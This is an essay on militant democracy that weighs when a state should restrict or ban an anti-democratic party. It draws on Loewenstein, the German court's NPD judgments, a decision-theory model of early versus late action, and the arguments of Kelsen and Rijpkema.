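# When to act against intolerant movements: the choice between too early and too late

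## What is the timing dilemma?

A democracy normally gives a party that wants to abolish it the same rights as any other party, including the rights to register, recruit, hold rallies, collect public money, stand for election and govern if it wins enough seats. Many democracies therefore keep some legal means of restricting such a party before it gets that far. The timing dilemma is about when to use them. A state that acts early restricts people who have harmed nobody and may never do so. If it waits for proof, that proof may not come until the movement is in government and runs the police, the courts and the next election. As a movement grows, the evidence that it is dangerous builds up, but the state becomes less able to stop it.

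A democracy that allows itself to restrict the political rights of those who would abolish it, before they break the criminal law, is usually called a militant democracy. The term goes back to Karl Loewenstein, a political scientist who left Germany when the Nazis came to power. Loewenstein (1937) argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* that fascism was a technique for taking power, with very little doctrine behind it, and that it worked because democracies granted fascists free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament. He wanted laws aimed at each part of the technique, and he accepted that they might violate fundamental principles for a time.

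The philosopher Karl Popper took up the same problem in 1945, in a footnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that Mounk reprints in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*. Popper thought it unwise to suppress the intolerant as long as argument and public opinion keep them in check. But he claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because they may refuse all argument and teach their followers to answer it with "fists or pistols" (quoted in *On the Paradox of Tolerance*).

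The best-known instrument of militant democracy is the party ban, in which the state dissolves a political party. In Germany only the Federal Constitutional Court may order one, and its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) describes the ban as the sharpest weapon a democratic state has against an organised enemy, and a double-edged one. *Analyzing The Risk Thresholds For Banning Political Parties After NPD II* (Hogan, 2022) counts nineteen European states that have banned parties since 1945. Hogan also points out that these bans are awkward because they are preventive. They dissolve a party to stop something it has not yet done, and nobody has to show that it committed an offence.

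### From 1% of the vote to government

Imagine a country with ten million voters. Its parliament has 100 seats, which go to parties in proportion to their votes, and only a two-thirds majority can amend the constitution. The leaders of a new party say in speeches that the next election they win should be the last.

At 1% of the vote, the party has 100,000 voters, a few thousand members and one seat. Officials know its programme, but neither they nor the party's leaders know whether anyone will remember it in ten years. Every tool is available because other people run the government, the courts and the police, and a ban would be easy to enforce. But it would also take a lawful choice away from 100,000 people to prevent something that a party this size cannot do. The National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), a neo-Nazi party, was in roughly this position in 2017. It had about 6,000 members,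 338 local representatives and nobody in the federal parliament (Molier and Rijpkema, 2018, *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*). The German court found its aims hostile to the constitution but refused to ban it because it lacked what the court called potentiality, meaning specific and weighty indications that the party's success was at least possible.

Some years later the imagined party has 15% of the vote and 15 seats. Officials now have a record to go on, including how its deputies vote, whom they hire and whether its stewards beat up hecklers. No other party will govern with it. Molier and Rijpkema use almost exactly this case to show how two sensible kinds of caution can conflict. Someone who asks how great the risk to democracy is will wait, since a party with 15 seats and no allies cannot take power. Someone who worries that a ban may radicalise supporters or drive them underground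 may conclude that the right moment has already passed, because the party now has enough followers to resist. A ban would also wrong 1.5 million voters, many of whom may have voted over rents or wages and never listened to the speeches. Hogan suggests that anti-democrats who stay inside the electoral process may adapt to the conduct of those around them, though he does not claim that they always will. What the party becomes therefore depends partly on how the state treats it, which makes forecasting even harder.

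With 34 seats the party can block any constitutional amendment, including one that would make it easier to restrict the party itself. Loewenstein described a similar deadlock in Germany after the September 1930 election, when no amendment could pass without votes from the people it was aimed at. A ban is still legally possible, and the evidence for it is now much better, but to enforce it the police would have to close the offices of a party that 3.4 million people voted for, including some police officers. The German court declined to make a concrete danger the condition for a ban because, it reasoned, by the time such a danger appeared the party might be too strong for anyone to enforce the ban. A late ban also looks bad because the other parties would be removing a competitor that might beat them.

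In *The Case for Banning Anti-Democratic Candidates*, the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller observes that banning an anti-democratic party doesn't seem worth the trouble while the party is small, and doesn't seem possible once it is large. The NPD escaped a ban because it was too weak. Europe Elects (2025) reports that supporters of the AfD, a much larger far-right party, now suggest that their party is too popular to ban.

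Then the party enters a coalition, takes the interior ministry, and wins a majority at the following election. If the imagined country follows the German rule, under which only the government or one of the houses of parliament can apply for a ban, the party now controls most or all of the possible applicants. It also commands the police. The court is still independent, but Hogan notes that politicians can deal with an inconvenient court in two familiar ways, by cutting its jurisdiction or filling it with allies. Officials now know nearly everything they wanted to know about the party, but they can do little with the knowledge. The people who suffer are now the opposition, the minorities the party dislikes, and everyone who will come of age without a real election to vote in, whereas at 1% they would have been the party's own members and voters.

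A movement has captured the state once it controls the bodies that could have stopped or removed it. In Germany this happened fast. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor recounts in Social Europe's *Ballots or Bans* (2025) that Hitler's party became the largest in parliament in 1932 and he became chancellor the next year. By her account, he then moved quickly to outlaw competing parties and to complete his seizure of power with the Enabling Act of 24 March 1933, which let new laws depart from the constitution. Elsewhere, capture may have no clear date. *As Good as It Gets* (2024) argues that party bans are largely useless against the gradual decay of institutions, because a ban requires conclusive evidence of planned action with some prospect of success. When capture is slow, there may be no single step that provides this evidence.

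### False alarm and missed threat

The state can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a restriction on a movement that would never have taken power or abolished democracy. A missed threat is a failure to restrict a movement that goes on to do both. The imagined country should have banned its party at 1%, but officials could not have known that at the time. Suppose twenty parties with similar programmes were polling 1% that year and only one of them was ever going to seize power. Banning all twenty would have meant nineteen false alarms, while banning none would have meant one missed threat.

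Nineteen against one does not settle the matter, because a false alarm is easier to correct than a missed threat. After a false alarm, a parliament or a court is still there to lift the ban. Germany proscribed socialism from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats came back after the repeal, as Loewenstein notes. Lifting a ban cannot give a politician back twelve years of a career, but the country can at least see its mistake and stop making it. After a missed threat, the movement can prevent its own removal if it controls the courts and elections that would otherwise have corrected the mistake.

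Acting too late is also easier to recognize than acting too soon. Once a state has dissolved a party, nobody can observe what the party would have done, and the officials who asked for the ban can always say that it worked. When a state fails to stop a real threat, the harm is obvious. People therefore remember many more cases of waiting too long than of acting too soon, and this would be true even if false alarms were far more common.

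All of this seems to favour acting early, but laws made for early action can themselves be used to capture a state. Müller warns that a democracy which defends itself by undemocratic means may end up destroying itself, and he gives Turkey as an example of a country far too quick to ban parties. Loewenstein's own survey includes a starker case, Austria. The government of Engelbert Dollfuss outlawed subversive movements of every kind in May 1933. Nine months later it crushed the Socialist party, which was loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. The two errors therefore differ in kind only while a ban can be reversed, which requires that somebody independent of the government that wanted the ban has the power to reverse it.

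### What a state can do, from observation to dissolution

So far the choice has looked like one between a ban and nothing. In practice states have a long list of measures. Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, sorted the laws that European democracies had passed or proposed against fascism into fourteen groups, and later practice has added a few more. From mild to severe, very roughly:

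- Observation by a political police or a domestic intelligence service. The Scandinavian countries and Switzerland had set up special police departments for the purpose by 1937.
- Prosecution of individuals for treason, incitement, rioting or illegal weapons. This is ordinary punishment and needs a crime.
- Laws against party uniforms, private militias and military training. Sweden, Norway and Denmark banned political uniforms in 1933, and Britain followed in 1936.
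- Limits on marches, meetings and propaganda, for instance when a party stages a march through a district whose residents are hostile to it.
- Exclusion of a party's supporters from the civil service, the army or teaching.
- Withdrawal of state money. Since July 2017 the German court has been able to cut off a party's public funding and tax benefits for six years at a time, even if the party is too weak to ban.
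- Refusal to register a party. The Loop's *When democracy defends itself* cites a Romanian law of 2003 that bars parties whose activities undermine constitutional democracy, subject to review by the courts.
- Disqualification of individual politicians. The German constitution allows it, but all four attempts had failed by early 2024, as Müller reports.
- Loss of seats in parliament, which Czechoslovakia imposed by a statute of 1933 on the deputies of subversive parties.
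- Dissolution of the party, usually with confiscation of its property and a prohibition on founding it again under another name.

Kouroutakis (2025), in *Against Militant Democracy*, calls prohibition the "hard" version of militant democracy and the regulation of parties and their members the "soft" one. He prefers a model that addresses voters' demand for anti-democratic parties rather than the supply of those parties, as a ban does.

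The milder measures ease the dilemma somewhat, because a state that uses them early wrongs fewer people if the alarm turns out to be false. Observation can also give officials the evidence they lack at 1%, but it can spoil evidence too. An earlier case against the NPD collapsed in 2003 because state informants in the party's upper ranks had contaminated the evidence. Some measures may also be harsher than they sound. The NPD received €1.3 million from the state in 2015 and depended heavily on it, and Molier and Rijpkema cite two German jurists who think that cutting off such a party's funding could effectively ban it.

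### Whether, against whom, and when

Arguments about banning a party often run together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether a democracy may ever restrict its opponents in this way. The jurist Hans Kelsen defended a tolerant, procedural democracy that would let even anti-democrats win power, a model that, according to Hogan, few states follow today. As Müller describes it, the usual argument against such restrictions is that nothing can save democracy if most people want to be rid of it, and ordinary politics should deal with its opponents if they are a minority. Müller replies that these critics idealise ordinary politics by assuming a clean contest whose losers accept the result.

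Whether a movement is one to act against depends on its aims and conduct. A party that wants to abolish the monarchy or rewrite the electoral law may be fully democratic. The case is harder when a party would keep elections but make it difficult for some groups to vote.

German legal history shows that a state can answer both of these questions without considering timing. When the German court banned the Communist Party in 1956, it held that a party's aims were enough, even if the party had no prospect of achieving them in the foreseeable future, so the judges did not have to decide when to act. The potentiality requirement of 2017 changed that. Molier and Rijpkema also find that the German court and the European Court of Human Rights largely agree on what makes a party anti-democratic, and that the open question between them is how close the danger must be.

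Loewenstein thought that the chances of containing a fascist movement depended partly on whether the laws came early or late, and that the right time had been shortly after Germany went National Socialist. But he named that moment four years afterwards, and he gave no rule for recognising the next one in advance. Two people can agree that a democracy may ban parties and that the party in the example deserves it, and still disagree about when to apply for the ban, whether at 1%, 15% or 34%.

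## Can the best moment to act be calculated?

A disagreement about when to ban a party may be about facts, such as how likely the party is to take power or how hard it would be to stop later. Decision theory can help separate these questions. Analysts assign a variable to each quantity, guess its value, and compare the expected losses from acting now, acting later and never acting. Nobody can measure the quantities well enough to settle a real case this way, but the exercise is still worth doing because some of its results are hard to see without the arithmetic.

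### A model with two chances to act

Suppose officials can restrict a movement now or at one later date. Let q be the chance that the movement, if left alone, would take power and abolish democracy, and let L be the loss if it does. Let C be the harm from restricting it, including the wrong done to members and voters, any unrest, and the damage to political competition. Early action works with probability e1 and late action with probability e2, which is normally lower because the movement has grown.

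Between the two dates officials may see a warning sign, such as a party militia or a published plan to purge the courts. The hit rate, h, is the chance that the sign appears if the movement would in fact abolish democracy. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it appears if the movement would not. The three policies then have these expected costs:

- Acting now costs C + q(1 − e1)L. Officials pay C for certain, and they still suffer L if the movement is dangerous and the restriction fails.
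- Never acting costs qL.
- Waiting for the sign costs C × [qh + (1 − q)f] + qL(1 − h × e2). The square brackets hold the chance that the sign appears at all, true or false. Late action prevents the loss only if the sign appears and the action then works, which is why h and e2 are multiplied.

Weighing a harm by how likely it is will be familiar to lawyers. The American judge Learned Hand applied the idea to a free-speech case in 1950.

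These numbers are invented for illustration. Let L be 100 and C be 4, so losing democracy is 25 times as bad as restricting a movement. Early action works nine times in ten (e1 = 0.9) and late action half the time (e2 = 0.5). The sign has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| Policy | Expected cost if q = 10% | Expected cost if q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5 | 4.2 |
| Never act | 10 | 2 |
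| Wait for the sign | 6.68 | 1.66 |

At 10%, acting now is best. If officials wait, the sign appears 17% of the time, so the expected loss from restrictions is 0.68. The movement still takes power 6% of the time, because the sign fails to appear or the late restriction fails, and this adds 6, for a total of 6.68. Waiting would be better only if e2, the chance that a late restriction works, were above 0.71. Acting now would still be better even with a perfect sign, which always appeared for dangerous movements and never for others, because half of all late restrictions would still fail and the expected loss from waiting would fall only to 5.4.

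At 2% the order changes. The expected loss from acting now is more than twice that from doing nothing, and waiting is slightly better than doing nothing. With these numbers, officials should ignore the sign if q is below about 1.1%, wait if q is between 1.1% and 6.8%, and act at once if q is higher.

The example favors waiting in one respect, because it uses the same C for early and late restriction, although a late ban wrongs more voters. If C is 8 instead of 4 for late restriction, the loss from waiting is 2.11 at q = 2%, and doing nothing becomes the best policy.

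### Why most warnings are false

When harmless movements far outnumber dangerous ones, even a fairly accurate warning sign can produce mostly false alarms. If each of 1,000 movements has a 2% chance of abolishing democracy, about 20 are dangerous and 980 are not. A sign that catches 80% of the dangerous movements and wrongly flags 10% of the others will appear for 16 of the 20 and 98 of the 980, so 98 of the 114 warnings, or 86%, are false.

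Under the model's assumptions, officials should still act on these warnings. A movement that has shown the sign has a 14% chance of being dangerous, so restricting it late prevents an expected loss of 7, which is more than the loss of 4 that the restriction causes. Someone may accept this arithmetic and still object to the policy, because across the 1,000 movements it restricts 98 harmless ones to stop eight takeovers, and 12 more takeovers happen anyway.

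In *Walking the Talk*, Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2023) tested whether a party's behaviour before an election could warn of democratic decline once it governed. They used ratings from 665 country experts, who judged whether a party's leaders were committed to free multiparty elections, demonised their opponents, encouraged political violence, and would override minority rights if the majority wished it. They combined these ratings into an anti-pluralism index from 0 to 1 and counted parties above 0.43 as anti-pluralist. They then took 771 cases from 1970 to 2018 in which a party gained or kept the leadership of a democracy's government after an election. For each case, they checked whether the country was in substantial democratic decline a year later, meaning a fall of more than 10% on a standard index of electoral democracy.

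Decline followed 56 of the 193 victories by anti-pluralists (29%) and 36 of the 578 victories by pluralists (6%). On its own, the index also predicted decline better than a measure of populism did. But if every anti-pluralist victory is treated as a warning, warnings preceded only 61% of the declines, and 71% of the warnings were false. Of the victories that no decline followed, 20% still drew a warning. Silvio Berlusconi's Forza Italia scored 0.72 in 2001, and Italy's institutions remained largely intact. The Bulgarian party GERB scored only 0.13 when it won power in 2009, and the country's democratic institutions then declined substantially.

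Some of the false warnings may only have been early, because a warning counts as false if no decline had begun within a year. Looking two or three years ahead did not change the main conclusions, however. The experts rated many elections long after they took place, so hindsight may have improved the hit rate. A 10% fall on an index is also much less severe than the abolition of democracy, so if the sign were used to predict abolition, a larger share of its warnings would probably be false.

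Waiting looks worse if the example uses the index's hit rate and false-alarm rate instead of the invented ones. At q = 10%, waiting has an expected loss of 7.9, compared with 5 for acting now. At q = 2%, its expected loss is 2.2, which is higher than that of never acting, because 94% of the warnings would be false and officials would do better to ignore them.

The warning sign can also appear late. Poland's Law and Justice party scored 0.23 when it first won power in 2005 and 0.71 when it returned in 2015. Hungary's Fidesz and Turkey's AKP also scored as pluralist at first. The index would not have given officials grounds to restrict any of these parties at the start. The index is also a poor guide to small parties, since every party in the test had already won. If a flagged opposition party has a one-in-ten chance of leading the next government, the 29% falls to roughly 3%, and that is still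 only the chance of a decline.

### What waiting is worth when a choice cannot be undone

Economists faced a similar problem when debating whether to build on wild land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry developed the idea that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the alternative is irreversible. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis had missed this value because it treated uncertain future benefits as if they were certain to equal their average.

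*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) reduces the argument to two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it until later. Development is permanent, and by the second period the planner will know what the land is worth developed or preserved. Suppose that developed land will then be worth 10 and preserved land either 0 or 18, with equal chances. A planner who must fix the second-period use today compares 10 with the average of 9 and chooses development. A planner who can wait will develop if preserved land is worth 0 and preserve if it is worth 18, for an average of 14. The difference of 4 is the option value. In general, option value is the average of the best outcomes minus the best of the average outcomes. It can never be negative, and it does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

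Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found a similar value in business investment. In their example, a firm can build a factory now, at a cost it can never recover, or wait a period to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Even if the investment looks profitable today, waiting may be better because the firm can avoid the loss if the price falls. Fisher argued that this option value and the environmental one are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they are related but distinct. The environmental version measures what learning is worth to someone who has already chosen to preserve, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of preserving when learning will follow.

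Information about a hostile movement can be valuable even when it is a mistake for a democracy to wait for it. In the example at q = 10%, officials who have already waited and have no sign to go on do best by restricting the movement late, with a loss of 9. The sign reduces that loss to 6.68, so it is worth 2.32 to them, but acting at the start would have meant a loss of only 5.

Fisher states that postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. A government that leaves a movement alone may lose the option to act, whereas the landowner loses little control over the land by waiting. The OECD, in its account of the same theory, notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. The argument for keeping options open therefore supports waiting if the ban is the irreversible step, and acting if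 the takeover is.

Neither a ban nor a takeover is always permanent. Germany's ban on socialism ended, and some countries recover from a takeover. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that tracks democracy worldwide, reports that 46% of the democratic declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 were reversed after democracy had broken down. Most of these reversals came fairly quickly, on average within five years of the start of the decline. L is therefore finite, but it is still large, because those years may include killings and exile that no later election can repair. Stopping a decline before democracy breaks down is harder. Only about 20% of democracies in decline managed it, according to figures that Medzihorsky and Lindberg cite. This suggests that e2 may not stay high after a hostile party has taken office, though the figure includes countries where nobody seriously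 tried to stop the party.

Because the case for waiting depends so heavily on e2, a government could use early action to keep late action possible rather than to restrict the movement. It could, for instance, make it harder for a new majority to pack the constitutional court or take over the body that runs elections. In the example at q = 10%, raising e2 from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces the cost of waiting to 4.68, below the cost of acting now. Such protections have drawbacks too, but they bind whoever wins, so nobody has to forecast which party is dangerous.

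### How 37 democracies balance the two errors

Botelho and Garoupa (2023), in *Regulating Parties by Constitutional Rules in Liberal Democracies*, treat the law of political parties as an attempt to balance two mistakes, restraining a democratic party and tolerating an anti-democratic one. They call the first a false negative and the second a false positive, the reverse of what many readers would expect. In their scheme, whether a decision is a mistake depends on whether the party is anti-democratic, while in the model above it depends on what would have happened without intervention. Banning a tiny neo-Nazi party that was never going to win is therefore correct in their scheme but a false alarm in the model.

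They argue that in a liberal democracy restraining a democratic party is a worse mistake than tolerating an anti-democratic one, so such states should accept more of the second mistake. In the example, L is 25 times C, but the expected loss from tolerating an anti-democratic party is only qL, because most such parties never take power. With the example's numbers, leaving a movement alone has a lower expected loss than restricting it early whenever q is below about 4.4%. The argument and the example can therefore lead to the same decision about most small parties and different decisions about a large one that is close to government.

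Botelho and Garoupa then borrow a distinction from the economist Steven Shavell, who compared regulating a dangerous activity in advance with making people liable for it afterwards. A state can vet parties before they register, or let anyone found a party and take it to court later. Vetting suits a country that fears anti-democratic parties more than it fears excluding legitimate ones, while later proceedings suit a country with the opposite concern. Indirect rules, such as conditions on public funding, avoid a ban but can burden every new party and protect the established ones. Botelho and Garoupa expect most democracies to mix these tools, and countries emerging from dictatorship to be less tolerant.

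To test the model, researchers asked experts in 37 democracies eleven questions about the rules in force in 2021. Constitutions in 46% of the countries prohibited certain kinds of party, and 76% of the countries could sanction or ban a party for anti-democratic activity. Only 8% had a high court check a party's constitutionality before registration, though 84% had some registration law. Germany combined weak control in advance with strong control afterwards, and no country had the opposite combination. In the model's terms, very few democracies try to stop a hostile party when it forms, but most can act later.

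A statistical method that groups countries by the similarity of their rules put 29 countries in one large, less regulated group and the other eight in four smaller groups, with Australia and Germany furthest apart. Countries with higher freedom scores, and those with a common-law tradition, tended to regulate parties less. Neither membership of the European Convention on Human Rights nor the proportionality of the electoral system made a clear difference.

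The findings fit the theory but are a weak test of it. The sample is small and not random, and the link with freedom could run either way, since restrictive party laws may themselves lower a country's freedom score. Botelho and Garoupa also cite an earlier European study by Angela Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa, which found that states with an authoritarian past were no more likely to ban parties than states without one. This counts against the expectation about former dictatorships. Above all, the survey recorded which rules countries had, not whether their democracies survived, so a government can use it to learn what other democracies have chosen but not to work out when to act.

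### Where the calculation breaks down

The model's most obvious weakness is that nobody knows q. In the example, the best policy changes from waiting to acting at once when q rises above 6.8%, so a careful forecaster who put the chance between 2% and 10% could not rule out either policy.

Historical averages are of limited help. By 2016, the risk that American democracy would break down was less than 1 in 3,000 a year, according to estimates published by Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. The same method gives a risk 78 times higher for Germany in 1932, but that is still less than 2.6% for the year. An official who used that figure with the example's other numbers would have waited, and German democracy ended the next year. One failure does not prove the estimate wrong, because unlikely things do happen. But the method uses a country's income, growth,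 political history and neighbours, and leaves out the fact that the largest party in parliament wanted to abolish democracy.

Researchers also disagree about which signs should raise the estimate. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) found little evidence linking past breakdowns to falling public support for democracy or to eroding norms among elites. Medzihorsky and Lindberg's results suggest that a party's conduct helps predict at least the milder outcome, democratic decline. An official who accepted both findings might still not know whether q for a given party was 2% or 10%.

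The chances of success are no better known. Schmotz and Gerschewski write in *Is Militant Democracy Effective?* that there is "remarkably little systematic evidence" on whether party bans strengthen democracy. They note that observers often credit bans with protecting West German democracy and blame them for contributing to Turkey's slide towards authoritarian rule. If a ban can make a takeover more likely, e1 may even be negative, and a government that acted early would incur C and increase the danger.

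A very large L causes a different problem. Losing democracy is arguably far more than 25 times as bad as banning a party. But if L is 10,000 and everything else stays the same, acting now is the best policy whenever q is above roughly 1 in 1,400. That would justify banning almost any party with a hostile programme and a few thousand members. The harm to those members and the evidence about any particular party would hardly affect the result.

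But a power to ban parties brings its own risk of a takeover, as Dollfuss's Austria showed. Let a be the chance that creating and using the power leads to the loss of democracy in this way. Acting now then adds an expected loss of aL. When L is huge, it dominates both sides of the comparison and nearly cancels out, so acting now beats never acting only if a is smaller than q × e1. For a party with a 1 in 1,400 chance of abolishing democracy, a would have to be below about 1 in 1,500, which no government could credibly promise. Anyone who appeals to the enormous stakes therefore has to count them on both sides and compare two small probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

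The model also assumes that a large enough benefit to everyone else can outweigh C and justify taking away some people's political rights. Many people reject that assumption, and for them a better estimate of q would not settle whether the state may act.

Finally, the movement can respond to the rule. The model treats q, h and f as fixed, but party leaders read court judgments. They may tone down their speeches before an election, a possibility that Medzihorsky and Lindberg acknowledge, or, as Hogan suggests, keep the party small or make it look small to stay below a legal threshold. If leaders only hide their aims, the hit rate falls. In the example at q = 10%, a drop from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the loss caused by waiting from 6.68 to 8.06. If the threat of a ban makes them give up those aims, q falls instead, and the rule has worked without anyone using it. Outside observers may be unable to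 tell the two cases apart for years.

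## Is it fair to restrict people for harm they have not yet done?

Acting on a warning sign may reduce the total expected loss even if most of the restricted movements were harmless. But a member of a harmless movement can complain that the state took away her political rights because of what other people were going to do, and the lower total loss gives her little reason to be satisfied.

### Punishment and prevention

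Criminal punishment requires proof that the accused did something the law had already forbidden, so people can avoid it by obeying the law, and the sentence is supposed to fit the offence. A preventive measure is based on a forecast of harm, so it can restrict people who have broken no law. It also has no obvious end, because nobody can say when a danger that never materialised has passed.

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the legal scholars Ashworth and Zedner examined the coercive measures that states use to prevent future harm, including police searches, detention before trial, civil orders, the detention of "dangerous" offenders and quarantine. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Preventive Justice Project*, which led to the book, scholars had written a great deal about when the state may punish but much less about when it may act to prevent harm.

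One objection to prevention is that someone who intends to do wrong may still decide against it, and a state that steps in early takes that decision away from them. Parties change too, as leaders retire, factions leave and voters reject extreme positions. But they can also change for the worse, as Hungary's Fidesz did, so the possibility of change is as much a reason to watch a party as to leave it alone.

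Predictions are also poor, and most of the warnings in Medzihorsky and Lindberg's test were false. The members of a banned party cannot clear their names as a wrongly convicted prisoner might, through new evidence that somebody else committed the crime.

When there is no act to judge, officials end up judging opinions. They have to decide which statements in a programme are threats and which speakers mean what they say, and their own politics may affect their decisions. Germany's 1922 law for the protection of the republic covered only overt crimes, such as assassinations and attempted coups. Schupmann argues in the draft paper *Otto Kirchheimer & Militant Democracy* that conservative officials and judges still came to use it disproportionately against the left. He sees the same bias in the case of a communist who received a severe sentence for high treason merely for reciting revolutionary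 poems.

These objections cannot rule out prevention altogether, because every legal system relies on it. A *Book review* of *Preventive Justice* lists old English examples such as possession offences and the power to bind people over when a court expects them to breach the peace. Someone who stores explosives has broken a known rule, even if nothing has blown up. A traveller in quarantine has broken no rule, but the state does not blame her and releases her once she can no longer infect anyone. The members of a banned party may also have broken no law, yet the state has publicly called their party an enemy of democracy, perhaps for good. They keep more freedom than someone in quarantine, though, since they can still vote, speak and usually join another party.

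Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but they argue that it also has a duty of justice to respect the rights of the people it restrains. Carvalho (2015) explains in *Review of Preventive Justice* that they worry protection usually wins when these duties conflict. They propose restraining preventive powers much as the law restrains punishment. The state should presume that people are harmless, as a criminal court presumes that they are innocent, and use coercion only as a last resort. Anyone subject to a preventive measure should have procedural safeguards, and the measure should be open to outside scrutiny and review. In *The rise and restraint of the preventive state*, Zedner and Ashworth (2019) describe how demands for public protection lead states to rely increasingly on such measures.

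These limits were proposed mainly for individuals, but they carry over to parties fairly easily. A government that wanted a ban would have to prove the danger to a court, show the party the evidence, explain why a milder measure would not be enough, and periodically justify keeping the ban. A state that acts early, when it has little evidence, should therefore normally use mild measures, such as observation or restrictions on uniforms and marches, though these requirements don't determine exactly when it should act.

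Carvalho mainly criticizes the book for assuming that the principles of punishment are sound and extending them to prevention. He points out that preventive measures get part of their legitimacy from the same respect for liberty that the principles are meant to protect. This is especially true of party bans, where the state restricts political freedom in the hope of saving it. General rules about coercion therefore can't settle whether a ban is fair, because that also depends on what democracy is and why anyone should value it.

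### Kelsen's refusal

Hans Kelsen watched the Weimar Republic collapse, and the Nazis persecuted him for his Jewish origins. Yet he argued, both in 1932 and after 1945, that a democracy must not save itself by overriding the majority. Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, trace this position to the foundations of his theory of democracy.

Kelsen started from relativism, the view that nobody can prove a political value to be absolutely right. If so, nobody's political will deserves more weight than anybody else's. The state still has to force some rules on people who dislike them, and it can justify this only if the rules match the will of as many people as possible, which means letting the majority decide. The majority may be ignorant, but nobody else has a better claim to decide. A government that stays in power against the majority's will has therefore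 already ended democracy, even if it meant to protect it.

Kelsen expected minorities to have some protection even so, because every political position could compete for support and open debate would produce compromises that protected them from extreme policies. He also did not extend tolerance to the use of force. In his view, the state may therefore act once a party uses violence, but not while it campaigns peacefully, whether it has 1% of the vote or 49%.

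Baume and Ragazzoni doubt that anyone can separate opinions from acts as clearly as this requires. Kelsen admitted that it may be hard to tell spreading ideas from preparing a coup, and he thought a democracy had to live with that danger. They also think he was too optimistic about compromise. A majority that can govern alone may have little reason to make concessions, particularly to a religious or linguistic minority that will never win an election. There is also no obvious compromise between a party that wants to end elections and one that wants to keep them.

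Kelsen's appeal to the majority also doesn't apply to most bans. The Nazis had 37% of the vote in 1932, so even a ban that late would not have overridden a majority. Even if an anti-democratic party did win a majority, most voters might not oppose democracy. An essay on OUPblog notes that some citizens put partisan interests ahead of democratic principles, and many others are only weakly committed to those principles.

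Kelsen can object to a ban at 1% or 15% only by relying on another of his requirements, that a minority must have a full opportunity to become the majority. But a party that abolishes elections takes this opportunity away from everyone else. Gustav Radbruch, a German jurist who had shared Kelsen's relativism, changed his position in 1934 and now thought that a democratic state should tolerate every opinion except those that claim to be absolute and do not respect the rules of democracy.

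Kelsen could reply that democrats are responsible for the wrong they do by imposing a ban, but not for the wrong anti-democrats do if they abolish elections. He wrote that democrats must stay "faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking", in the hope that the idea of liberty will return. Baume and Ragazzoni point out that he never argued from the costs and benefits of restrictions. Better evidence that bans work would therefore not have changed his mind. This reply will not convince someone who thinks citizens owe it to each other to keep democracy working, as well as to avoid doing wrong themselves.

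### Democracy as self-correction

The Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh proposed a different answer in his inaugural lecture of 1936. Rijpkema (2015), in *Weerbare democratie*, calls that lecture the first philosophical foundation for militant democracy and develops its best argument into a full theory. The argument goes like this:

1. In a democracy the people can revoke their decisions. They choose a policy, live with the results, and change it if they think they made a mistake.
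2. A decision to abolish democracy is different, because it destroys the means by which people could peacefully reverse it.
3. A democracy may therefore prevent that one decision, even if a majority wants it.

Van den Bergh's lecture can also be read more broadly, as requiring parties to accept certain basic values, such as freedom of religion and equality before the law, before they may compete in elections. Rijpkema rejects this reading because a wider ground for bans is easier to abuse. If a party wanted to close the mosques but leave elections, rival parties and the press alone, the state could ban it on the broader reading. On Rijpkema's reading, the case for a ban is much weaker, because the party's opponents could still campaign, win the next election and reverse the policy. Other laws or a constitution may still forbid the policy itself.

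Rijpkema thinks self-correction depends on three things. Voters must be able to judge governments in free, secret and regular elections. Other parties must be able to compete, because an election is useless if there is no realistic alternative to the government. And people must be free to criticise policies and suggest better ones. A party that threatens any of these principles is a legitimate target for a ban.

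Majorities can make other irreversible decisions, such as starting a war or letting a species die out, and nobody proposes to ban every party that might do so. A defender of the theory can answer that voters can still remove the government and choose a different policy after a disastrous war, but not once elections have been abolished.

It is harder to defend the claim that people can never peacefully restore democracy once it has been abolished. Many countries have done so, and Chile's military government gave up power after losing a referendum in 1988. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because rulers may refuse to allow a peaceful return to democracy, but its strength depends on how great that risk is.

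The political theorist Nitzschner objects in *Democratising militant democracy?* that theories like Rijpkema's favour existing institutions. Once a country has equated democracy with its present elections, a movement that wants something radically different may look like an enemy. For example, a party might want to replace elections with assemblies of citizens chosen by lot because it believes they would correct mistakes faster. Rijpkema could ask whether citizens could still reverse the change. That is a reasonable test, but a court would have to apply it to institutions that nobody has tried.

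Rijpkema separates the right to intervene from the decision to use it. The state has the right as soon as an anti-democratic threat appears, but it should normally wait until the danger from the party exceeds what Kirshner calls the "democratic costs" of banning it, which exist even when the party is a splinter group. Rijpkema considers it too early to ban a party that has just been founded, and too late once officials are counting the votes that may give it a majority. Between these points, the government chooses when to act and the courts make the final decision.

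That leaves a very wide interval, which includes most of the imagined party's rise from one seat to government. To narrow it, officials would need to estimate both the danger and the harm a ban would do, with all the difficulties of calculating expected losses. Rijpkema is more definite about who should decide. He wants more than one level of courts, supervision from outside the country, and an authority at some distance from politics to request the ban. He therefore dislikes the German system, in which governments and parliaments apply for a ban and a single court decides.

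If democracy is valuable because people can correct their mistakes, as Rijpkema argues, they should also be able to correct a mistaken ban. He already wants democracies to ban the party but welcome its former members back and keep discussing the issues it raised. A regular review of the ban would fit the same idea.

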